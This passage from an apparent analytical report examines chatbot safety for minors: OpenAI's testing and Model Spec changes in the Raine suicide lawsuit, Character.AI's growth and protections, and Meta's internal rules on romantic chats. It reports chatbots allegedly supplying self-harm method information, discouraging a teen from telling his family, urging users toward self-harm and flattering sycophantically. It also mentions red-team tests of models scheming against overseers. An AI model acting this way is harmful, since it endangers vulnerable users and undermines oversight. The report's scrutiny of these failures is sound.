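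The compressed tests covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI defined these risks as incidents that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Neither the Post's sources nor OpenAI described the tests as covering how the model treated minors, so another month of testing might have found nothing relevant to a 14-year-old asking for advice.

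Other testing of GPT-4o lasted much longer. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested versions of the model from early March to late June. Their topics included self-harm and the risk of users treating the model as a person.

| Phase | Outside testers | Version | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Single-turn |
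| 2 | 30 | Early safety measures in place | Single- and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safety measures | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in the phone app | Multi-turn, by live voice |

The claim that GPT-4o had only a week of safety testing is wrong. But the red teaming continued for about six weeks after the launch, and much of it concerned the new voice feature, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* notes that OpenAI had postponed the voice feature to the autumn for further safety tests. OpenAI was evidently willing to delay part of a product. The system card doesn't specify how much of the work before 13 May dealt with the text chatbot released that day.

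### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing further. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) summarises the report as saying that testing time had fallen from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change "reckless". Some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its models helping people with biological weapons.

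OpenAI answered that safety remained a priority and pointed to automated tools and to tests on nearly finished models. Automation does weaken the comparison, because a shorter testing period can include as many tests. Two people splitting 2,000 replies would need about 50 hours to grade them at three minutes each, while software can do it in minutes. But a shorter period leaves less time for work that depends on people, such as spending hours with a model and thinking about what seems wrong.

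Testing a nearly finished model saves time but can miss whatever changes afterwards, as with the April 2025 update to ChatGPT. But OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates.

Companies can also drop tests entirely without shortening the time allowed for testing. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop checking models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people. The company had been concerned about elections and propaganda, not child safety. Still, persuasion was the only one of four risk categories in which GPT-4o had scored above "low".

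### Why coverage can matter more than time

GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm in OpenAI's older test for disallowed content and 73.5% on requests for self-harm instructions in a newer test. Each score is the share of replies that another AI model judged not to break OpenAI's safety policies. The Raines cite both figures from the GPT-5 system card, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the same numbers.

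| Model | Older test, self-harm | Newer test, intent | Newer test, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.3% | 89.9% |

The lawsuit describes the older test as single-turn, while the newer one is mostly multi-turn. Conversations in the newer test resemble real use, and the user may make a worrying request indirectly or after many ordinary messages. The chatbot then has to connect what the user said at different points, while the earlier exchanges may make it more inclined to agree.

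OpenAI also made the newer test harder and expected lower scores because it was harder, so the 26.5-point drop can't be attributed to longer conversations alone. The 73.5% figure is a test score and doesn't mean that GPT-4o gave a harmful reply to about a quarter of the real users who raised the subject.

On the older test, all four models scored within 1.6 points of each other, and GPT-4o tied for first. On the newer test for instructions, GPT-4o came last by 16 points. OpenAI says its recent models had "saturated" the older test, meaning that they scored so close to the maximum that it could no longer detect improvement, so OpenAI wrote a harder one. Chai's founder described the same pattern in his company's safety tests, but took it as a reason to stop using them.

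The Raines argue that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. They seem right about the published scores, but they overlook the red teamers, most of whom held multi-turn conversations. In August 2025, on the day the Raines first filed suit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post quoted in the complaint that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Single-turn tests wouldn't have measured that decline, even if OpenAI had run them for six months.

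### The tests OpenAI has added

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 without a test for emotional reliance or for conversations showing signs of delusion or mania. It wrote both tests later and ran them on the August model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 50.7% for emotional reliance and 27.3% for mental health. Low scores were likely because the company built the tests around cases that its models were handling badly. But once OpenAI had decided to measure the problem, the fix took less than two months. An update on 3 October, which the company prepared with more than 170 mental-health experts, raised both scores above 92%.

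OpenAI then made both tests part of its standard review before release. The card for the next model, GPT-5.1, compares three versions of ChatGPT's default model. Its scores for the two earlier versions differ from those OpenAI first published. The largest difference is in the August version's score for emotional reliance, which rose from 50.7% to 68.8%. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change over time, so scores are best compared within one card.

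| Default model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 15 August | 25.1% | 68.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5, 3 October | 94.4% | 98.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% | 95.0% |

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant even though the company's figures showed it scoring worse than its predecessor on both new measures. The declines were modest, and a company that blocked every release over a small drop on one test would rarely release a model. But test scores can affect a launch only if someone has decided how low is too low.

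Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added a third kind of test, in which an AI model plays a user over a long conversation. The earlier multi-turn tests used fixed dialogues and graded only the chatbot's last reply. In the new tests, the simulated user reacts to the chatbot, and the grader checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 99.9% of that model's replies followed the rules in the mental health tests, 96.3% in the emotional reliance tests and 91.3% in the self-harm tests. At 91.3%, a 20-reply conversation would contain between one and two replies that broke the rules on average, although failures probably cluster in particular conversations. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users.

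The same card describes thorough testing but lists no test of what a minor would see. Its "sexual/minors" category covers sexual content about minors, whatever the user's age. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 80.6% on disallowed sexual content, down from 85.7% for its predecessor, and 70.3% on gore, down from 86.7%. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without added filters, then launched it with an extra filter for graphic erotic material and further restrictions for users it believed to be under 18. Teenagers' protection therefore depended on filters and age estimates whose performance the card doesn't report. OpenAI's first tests designed for users under 18 followed in August 2026, more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

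There is good evidence that OpenAI rushed its catastrophic-risk tests in 2024, since its own staff confirmed that testing time was compressed. For child safety, the word "cut" is misleading because some of the most relevant tests didn't exist at launch.

### Outside assessors and withheld models

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how leaders of the most advanced AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, with outside evaluators working inside the companies as a first step. The leaders were trying to coordinate, and Armstrong and colleagues had suggested with their 2013 model that agreements between teams could end a race in which each team cuts safety because the others do.

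OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment (whether they do what their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot's access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes OpenAI's voluntary decision to admit credible assessors.

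Little of this work is about minors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, since Transluce staff will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked outside groups to test whether the model could work alone for long periods, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. Embedded assessors could examine teenagers' emotional reliance on chatbots if a company asked them to, and they would have evidence that outsiders lack.

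Companies have also begun to hold models back. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports warnings from more than two dozen sources that AI's power is growing faster than human control of it. These cases count against the idea that competition always overrides safety. They also fit the theoretical models fairly well, because a company has strong reasons to stop when a failure could bring it down and weaker ones when the harm falls on a few of its users. OpenAI's decision to shelve erotic conversations, partly because of the risk to minors, is a partial counterexample.

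### The case for learning from gradual release

At a conference in April 2025, Altman argued that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback while the stakes are still fairly low. The Raines quote his remarks in their complaint.

The argument is partly statistical. Suppose a dangerous reply occurs in one conversation in a million. If 100 testers hold 100 conversations each, the chance that any of them will see it is about 1%. With ten million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times daily, and a company that is looking for it can find it within hours. Users also do things that testers don't think of. OpenAI built its harder tests from examples of real use, so the 73.5% score for GPT-4o depended on what the company learned from release. A company that waited until it had foreseen every problem would never launch, and pupils would go without a useful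 tutor.

Gradual release works best when early users are few, know they are testing something and can report what goes wrong. Minors using a free chatbot rarely meet those conditions. In the Common Sense Media survey described earlier, only a third of the minors who had seen something unsuitable from a chatbot had told a trusted adult. A company could also mistake a teenager's reliance on its chatbot for success. Absurd flattery in April 2025 drew public complaints within days because it was easy to spot and laugh at, but a slow change over hundreds of private messages doesn't attract that kind of attention.

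The feedback can also be slow. OpenAI published GPT-4o's lower self-harm score about 15 months after launching the model, and many people used it in the meantime. Releasing a less capable model early keeps the stakes lower for weapons, because the model is less likely to help with one, but a model of quite ordinary ability can still seriously harm a teenager in distress.

A company could release new models to adults first and open them to minors after seeing the results, which would keep most of the benefits of learning from use. It could also learn some of the same things by testing with simulated teenage users before any real person uses the model. But releasing to adults first works only if the company can tell who is an adult, and the age-estimation software that OpenAI planned to rely on for erotic conversations reportedly mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

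## Did OpenAI change its rules on suicide to keep users talking?

The lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o's safety tests also alleges, more seriously, that the company deliberately removed a protection for suicidal users because the protection cut conversations short.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. Over the next few months he told it about his anxiety and then about suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In the *First Amended Complaint*, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and kept talking after he disclosed suicide attempts. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

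The parents say his use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. They also say OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

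In a *News Alert* (2025), the family's lawyers add that 1.6% of his chats contained self-harm language in January and 17% in April, when he was sending 300 a day. At that rate, about 50 chats a day would have contained such language, far more than the software flagged. The lawyers may have counted more broadly than the software, or he may have sent 300 only on his busiest days. Both sets of figures show his condition getting much worse.

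The parents argue that OpenAI at first told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss suicide, replaced that rule in May 2024 with an instruction to keep talking, and weakened its rules again in February 2025. They say it made both changes to increase engagement. The rules are public, but OpenAI's reasons for their wording are not.

### What the rules required

OpenAI's early rules were a set of behaviour guidelines dated July 2022. OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec in May 2024 and revised the Model Spec in February 2025.

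| Document | Requests for harmful material | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | No separate instruction on the page reproduced in the complaint |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm | Let them feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, do not "change or quit the conversation" |
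| Model Spec, February 2025 | Must not encourage or enable self-harm; urge immediate help if danger is imminent | Much the same, but "never change or quit the conversation" |

The wording of the 2022 rule was narrower than a ban on any discussion of suicide, which is how the parents read it. OpenAI listed self-harm among the kinds of "inappropriate content" a user might request, and called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". A 15-year-old who writes that she wants to die isn't requesting content, though someone applying the rule strictly might have refused her anyway, because the rule's word "depicts" is broad. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI updated the guidelines in December 2022, so the July wording may not have stayed in force until 2024, as the parents claim it did.

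OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) separates rules, which nobody can override, from defaults, which developers and users can. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a rule, while the instruction to stay in the conversation is a default, and the passage containing that instruction refers readers back to the ban. OpenAI therefore ranked the ban above the instruction to keep talking, contrary to the complaint, which calls engagement the "primary directive". The parents are right, though, that OpenAI was now explicitly telling ChatGPT to keep talking to suicidal users.

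The lawyers' account of the second change is weaker. They write that in February 2025 OpenAI downgraded the ban to advice about taking care. In the revised Spec, OpenAI (2025) did move the ban into a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", but it repeated the ban word for word and gave it the highest level of authority, the same as the rules on weapons and copyright. The example that follows is a refusal with a crisis-line number. The softer phrase the lawyers quote, about trying to prevent "imminent real-world harm", comes from a separate rule that OpenAI illustrated with examples about a gas leak and a chainsaw.

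The complaint is correct that self-harm isn't on the February list of "disallowed content". That matters less than it seems, because OpenAI also required its models to refuse some requests outside the list, such as requests for help with crimes.

Other February changes did favour longer conversations. OpenAI changed its instruction that ChatGPT "should not" quit the conversation to "should never", and told it to help users explore what they were experiencing instead of concentrating on "fixing" the problem. Neither version of the mental-health passage limits how long ChatGPT should continue or covers a user who returns to the subject night after night.

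If the parents describe the conversations accurately, ChatGPT broke the written ban in force throughout the months Adam used the chatbot. This suggests that OpenAI failed to make ChatGPT follow the rule. That could be as dangerous as a bad rule, but it isn't evidence that the company removed the protection on purpose.

### Did the new rules change ChatGPT's behaviour?

The parents emphasise that OpenAI published the first Model Spec five days before it launched GPT-4o. OpenAI intended the Spec as guidance for the people who produce training data, so publishing it didn't immediately change how a chatbot behaved. The published text can't have shaped the model launched that month, because OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the document in its current form, and outside red teamers had been testing versions of GPT-4o since March. However, parts of the Spec came from older training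 guidance, which may have influenced the model. In February 2025, OpenAI again wrote that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec.

OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, ChatGPT moved away from flat refusals more than a year before GPT-4o launched, and the launch date is weak evidence of the reason for the change. OpenAI published this statement on the day the Raines sued and included no training records, so the claim needs checking against documents from 2023.

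The growth in Adam's use doesn't show the effect of the rule change either, because one person's history isn't enough to separate that effect from other causes. His parents compare December with March, a period that began well before the February revision. He was also increasingly distressed, which could have led him to write more under any rules. In late March, OpenAI released one of the GPT-4o updates that turned out to be sycophantic, and this may have affected his last two weeks more than any change to the Spec.

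### Should a chatbot keep talking to a suicidal user?

There is a good clinical reason to tell a chatbot to keep talking with someone who mentions suicide. Crisis counsellors listen and stay with a caller because someone who is turned away after disclosing suicidal thoughts may feel rejected and be less willing to tell anyone else. A reply of "I can't answer that" also doesn't tell the person where to find help. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs people to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in Britain and to a directory of helplines elsewhere.

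A study described by Fortune (2025) shows why one rule for every mention of suicide would work badly. McBain and colleagues consulted psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, wrote 30 questions about suicide and graded them by risk. Three chatbots regularly refused the six riskiest questions and generally advised people to seek help. They were less consistent on high-risk questions that were slightly more indirect. A blanket refusal would turn away a person who has suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, as in one of the medium-risk questions.

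The case against a chatbot talking with a suicidal user for hours is that ChatGPT couldn't do some of what a counsellor can. A counsellor has colleagues, can call for emergency help and tries to connect the caller with other people. In August 2025, OpenAI staff reviewed threats to harm others and could alert the police, but the company didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, in order to protect users' privacy. ChatGPT is also available all night, so a teenager who might otherwise have woken a parent can keep typing instead.

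In September 2025, a group of clinicians published an open letter, quoted in the complaint, about how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal thoughts. They wanted it to say immediately that it isn't human and can't provide the support needed, then direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. In its February examples, OpenAI had marked as wrong a similar reply, which says the chatbot isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a helpline number. OpenAI may have objected mainly to the reply's coldness, since the approved answer also gives crisis lines but begins with sympathy. Still, the clinicians wanted ChatGPT to attempt much less than OpenAI did.

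Longer conversations carry more risk even if ChatGPT is equally reliable throughout. If each reply has a 0.5% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 10% over 20 replies and about 78% over 300. But according to OpenAI's August post, reliability can fall as a conversation gets longer. The company gave the example of a chatbot that suggests a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that "goes against our safeguards".

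This admission gives the parents a stronger argument than the one about motive. OpenAI told ChatGPT never to quit these conversations, even though its safeguards could weaken as they went on. That combination was dangerous even if OpenAI meant the instruction only to help users. The parents, however, call the company's explanation a distraction, and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

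A better rule would refuse dangerous information every time, reply kindly to the person and bring in another human early.

### OpenAI's answer in court

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, by OpenAI's account, he told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

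The 100 referrals are compatible with much of what the parents allege. The parents also say that ChatGPT suggested help, but that it then continued the conversation. A chatbot can refer someone to help many times and still give a harmful answer in between. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they don't show that ChatGPT responded safely.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes OpenAI as also attributing the harm partly to Adam's "unforeseeable" or improper use of ChatGPT, and notes that the company's terms prohibited asking the chatbot for advice about self-harm. It is hard to accept that this use was unforeseeable, because OpenAI had written instructions for such conversations. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes a statement by the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, that the company had ignored the two changes to the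 Model Spec.

OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and reported in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. The transcripts can show how often ChatGPT followed its rules, but not why OpenAI wrote them.

### What would prove an engagement motive?

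The parents' evidence of motive is circumstantial. They point to the timing of the changes, the competition with Google and features of GPT-4o that encouraged long conversations. They also claim that internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without direct knowledge.

OpenAI gave other reasons for its rules. A note added in February 2025 to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presents the revision as a commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom. None of these explains the sentence about never quitting a conversation. The February Spec contains one commercial remark, that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will be "less competitive". OpenAI evidently believed that restrictions could drive customers away, though the remark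 concerns other companies' products and is unrelated to suicide.

Altman made a similar point in October 2025, when he wrote that mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less enjoyable for many users. He also denied that the company was "usage-maxxing". In April 2025, OpenAI chose the HH model partly because users returned to it more often, which makes an engagement motive more plausible. But that decision was separate from the rule changes, and OpenAI released HH after Adam's death.

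An OpenAI A/B test comparing how long users stayed after refusals and after supportive replies would be much better evidence, if a later message cited the result as a reason to change the rule. Drafts of the mental-health passage with its writers' comments would also help, as would the writers' testimony. The parents' case would be weaker if clinicians had advised OpenAI to use the same wording, or if training instructions from 2023 already contained it.

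The amended complaint cites no internal document of this kind. In its November 2025 and February 2026 statements about the litigation, OpenAI didn't explain who proposed the wording or why. The motive is therefore plausible but unproven on this evidence. More internal records could emerge from the Raine case or from newer ones, including the suits by eight state attorneys general described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

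### How the rules have changed since

OpenAI has moved back towards refusal for minors. *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* reports that the company is training ChatGPT not to engage with suicide or self-harm, even in fiction, when the user appears to be under 18. OpenAI treats anyone whose age is unclear as a teenager. This is close to the rule the parents wanted restored, but the clinical objection applies again if a distressed teenager gets only a refusal.

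OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from earlier in a conversation, so it can refuse a request that looks harmless by itself and suggest that the user seek support. The February 2025 Spec included a general instruction to take users' history into account, but its self-harm passage didn't explain how to recognise danger that builds up over many messages.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), parents who use ChatGPT's parental controls receive safety notifications about their teenager's use. In February 2026, the company was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify when the user might need support. Under the 2024 and 2025 rules, ChatGPT could encourage a suicidal user to talk to someone, but the user had to make contact.

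## How did Character.AI, Meta and xAI decide what minors could use?

Character.AI, Meta and xAI built chatbots that play friends and romantic partners. Before deciding how these characters should respond when a conversation turned dangerous, the problem OpenAI faced with its general assistant, they had to decide whether minors should be able to talk to the characters at all. At first, all three did little to keep minors out. The evidence about their reasons is uneven. Character.AI's founders discussed speed and risk in public interviews, journalists and prosecutors have obtained some of Meta's internal rules and messages, and accounts of xAI's thinking come mostly from unnamed former employees.

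### Why Character.AI's founders left Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were engineers on LaMDA, a Google language model designed for open-ended conversation. De Freitas had also helped develop an earlier model, Meena. Google kept both models from the public, and in 2021 the two men founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. They opened the Character.AI website in September 2022 and released a phone app in May 2023.

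The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January against Character.AI and both its founders, describes these decisions in detail. It is an accuser's document, but it quotes the founders' own interviews. In April 2023, an interviewer asked Shazeer why Google hadn't released LaMDA. He answered that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and weigh what they risk against what they could gain, while a startup could move faster. He said the plan for Character.AI was to build it and "launch as fast as we can".

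The same chatbot could be a bad bet for Google and a good one for a startup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it should earn $200 million but has a 5% chance of causing a scandal. A company that would lose $10 billion in the scandal has an expected loss of $500 million, so it should hold the product back. A startup worth $100 million can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $5 million. Neither calculation includes the harm to people. In the variation on the race model described earlier, safety also falls when a company would lose less from a failure.

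Kentucky goes further and alleges that the founders knew the technology was dangerous because of what had happened at Google. In June 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that LaMDA seemed to be sentient. Google disputed this and dismissed him. According to the complaint, Google then decided against releasing LaMDA, and the founders left "despite that knowledge" to start their company. But the complaint also says the company was founded in 2021, so the founders couldn't have known about Lemoine's claim when they left. They did know about it when they launched the product three months after he made it.

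The state also says Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release", but the interview remarks it quotes are milder. They show that he knew Google was worried about what such a chatbot might say, but not that he expected it to harm children.

In another interview, from January 2023, Shazeer said Character.AI would be "super super helpful" to people who were lonely or depressed. He also compared the work to alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there" and let people use it however they wanted. He evidently expected some users to be in distress and thought the product would help them, but he was content to find out after release how they used it.

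### Growth without profit

Character.AI's early growth attracted investors. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. In May 2023, it began selling a $9.99 monthly subscription that improved the chatbots' memory, sped up replies and let subscribers skip the queue when the service was busy.

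Kentucky says more than 20 million people used the product each month in 2025, for a total of more than two billion minutes a month. That averages about 100 minutes a month per person, or just over three minutes a day. The average includes everyone who tried the product once and left, so a much smaller group could be spending hours a day on it.

If users sent one message a minute and each message cost half a cent, the invented figure used earlier, those two billion minutes would cost $10 million a month. The company would need about a million subscribers, or 5% of its monthly users, just to pay for the computing.

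In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders. The Wall Street Journal put the price at about $2.7 billion. Part of that was for co-founder Shazeer's skills, so the price wasn't simply a reward for user growth. Still, the deal shows that investors and founders can make money from a popular chatbot before it makes a profit. Kentucky didn't sue Google, which says it played no part in developing Character.AI's products.

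Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application that attributes the company's inability to generate enough cash to high costs, possible litigation liabilities and "regulatory engagement". Koebler reports that, according to the filings, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the chief executive also mentioned operational difficulties, and that Disney has agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property.

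### How Character.AI let minors in

Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on the date of birth that users typed in, so a 12-year-old could claim to be 20. In a 2024 lawsuit, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, alleged that app stores had rated the product suitable for 12-year-olds until the middle of that year, when the rating rose to 17+. Parents can use an age rating to learn what to expect from an app, and the rating can trigger blocks they have set on a child's phone, but it doesn't verify the user's age.

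Character.AI has said that fewer than 10% of its users declared an age under 18. With 20 million users a month, that could still be almost two million minors, not counting any who lied about their age. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company tracked use by age group, including children under 13, though passages about usage are blacked out in the version of the complaint published in January. If the allegation is right, managers could see that children were using the product even though they didn't know every user's real age.

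Kentucky also points to characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, and alleges that the company created characters in response to demand and market trends. Users made many of the characters themselves, so the ones from children's shows don't prove that the company set out to attract young children, though they did give it a reason to expect them.

The company's main protections for minors came more than two years after launch, and close to lawsuits.

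| Date | Event | Treatment of minors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Website opens | Users state their own age |
| May 2023 | App and subscription launch | Users state their own age |
| August 2024 | Google licenses the technology | Users state their own age |
| 22 October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues | Company announces changes to the models minors use, and a notice after an hour's use |
| 9–12 December 2024 | Two more families sue in Texas | Three days later, company announces a narrower choice of characters for minors |

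The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they can't be the whole explanation. A company can't build and test a separate version for teenagers in three days, so the work announced in December must have started earlier. In its October announcement, the company also said it had recently introduced a pop-up directing people to a suicide-prevention line.

In March 2025, Character.AI began letting parents see how long a teenager spent on the app and with which characters, though not what they discussed. Journalists soon found that a teenager could avoid this monitoring by changing the email address on the account. In October 2025, the company announced it would end open-ended chats for minors.

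Character.AI said publicly throughout that it took safety seriously. By early 2024, its website promised that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". In October 2025, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company needed to keep building the safest AI platform for entertainment. The state of Kentucky calls these assurances deceptive.

### What the unredacted Kentucky complaint adds

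On 7 October 2026, Kentucky refiled its complaint without the redactions. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, describes several conversations from 2025 that the state says took place on Character.AI. In some, chatbots insulted a user's appearance or encouraged self-harm. The circumstances of the chats are unclear, and the state doesn't give every user's age, but it alleges that at least some were children.

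The best evidence of what the company knew is a March 2025 email to its help centre, in which a user reported that a chatbot had become aggressive, mocked them as "just a kid" with a mental illness and urged them to end their life. According to the complaint, the help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into the report. In June, the company received another report, this time from a minor. Both arrived after it had announced new protections in late 2024, so it had received warnings that those protections could fail.

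An email in a support queue is weak evidence of what executives knew. It doesn't show who read it, how many similar reports came in or what the company did next. Horwitz describes no memo in which managers weighed children's safety against growth. The filing is therefore much stronger evidence that Character.AI had been told about harmful replies than that it accepted them to keep people talking.

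Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz's request for comment, but has said it prioritises users' safety. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the behaviour and couldn't. This is mildly reassuring about the product in October 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2025, because the company had since added safeguards and a few test chats would easily miss a rare failure.

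The bankruptcy could undo some of those safeguards. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says it hopes to sell the platform as a working service and will otherwise close it. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case warning that the limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. They reserve the right to challenge any sale and want protection for the private conversations the company holds, including children's. A buyer looking for revenue might find both the teenage audience and its chat records valuable.

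### Meta's rules on romantic conversations

Meta earns most of its income from advertising, so it didn't need its chatbots to cover their own costs. It trained AI characters for engagement and could put them in apps that billions of people already used every day.

In August 2025, Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products. The document allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Under the standards, an acceptable reply wasn't necessarily an ideal one.

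Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. He said they were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He also acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

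The passage was probably deliberate. Several departments had signed off on the document, and although an error in one example can survive review in 200 pages, this was a permission with its own limit, which suggests that someone had thought about where to draw the line. The document doesn't explain why they drew it there. Meta may have wanted its characters to refuse less. The company counted unnecessary refusals as a fault in its engagement training, and a team told to reduce them might permit everything short of explicit sexual content. That would connect the rule to engagement, but it is a guess about motive.

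### Pressure from the top at Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 over child safety on its platforms. Internal messages filed in that case and reported by Reuters in January 2026 show that child-safety staff objected to Meta's plans for romantic chatbots. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, who headed child-safety policy, argued against letting adults create romantic companions presented as under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, agreed.

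In one of the messages, from February 2024, an employee wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to block explicit conversations for younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting that month, he wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed, and wanted the company to present its approach in terms of choice and avoiding censorship.

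In March 2024, another employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for a parental control that would turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused and said the decision was Zuckerberg's. This is the most important of the messages concerning minors, because a parental control would have let Meta keep racier conversations for adults while letting families opt out. The evidence of Zuckerberg's role is second-hand, since the employee was reporting what the AI group's leaders had said.

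Meta replied that New Mexico had selected documents to give a misleading picture, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. The February message supports this, but it doesn't address the point about parental controls. A ban on explicit conversations for younger teenagers also wouldn't cover older teenagers or romantic conversations that weren't explicit.

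The commercial explanation comes from unnamed sources. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits to make the characters more engaging, and that he didn't want to miss this trend as Meta had missed the rise of Snapchat and TikTok. Reuters later reported that he had scolded managers for launching too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the sources are right, competition for young people's attention directly affected the rules. The messages in the New Mexico case fit their account that he wanted fewer restrictions, but the meeting summary recorded the reason as choice rather than revenue.

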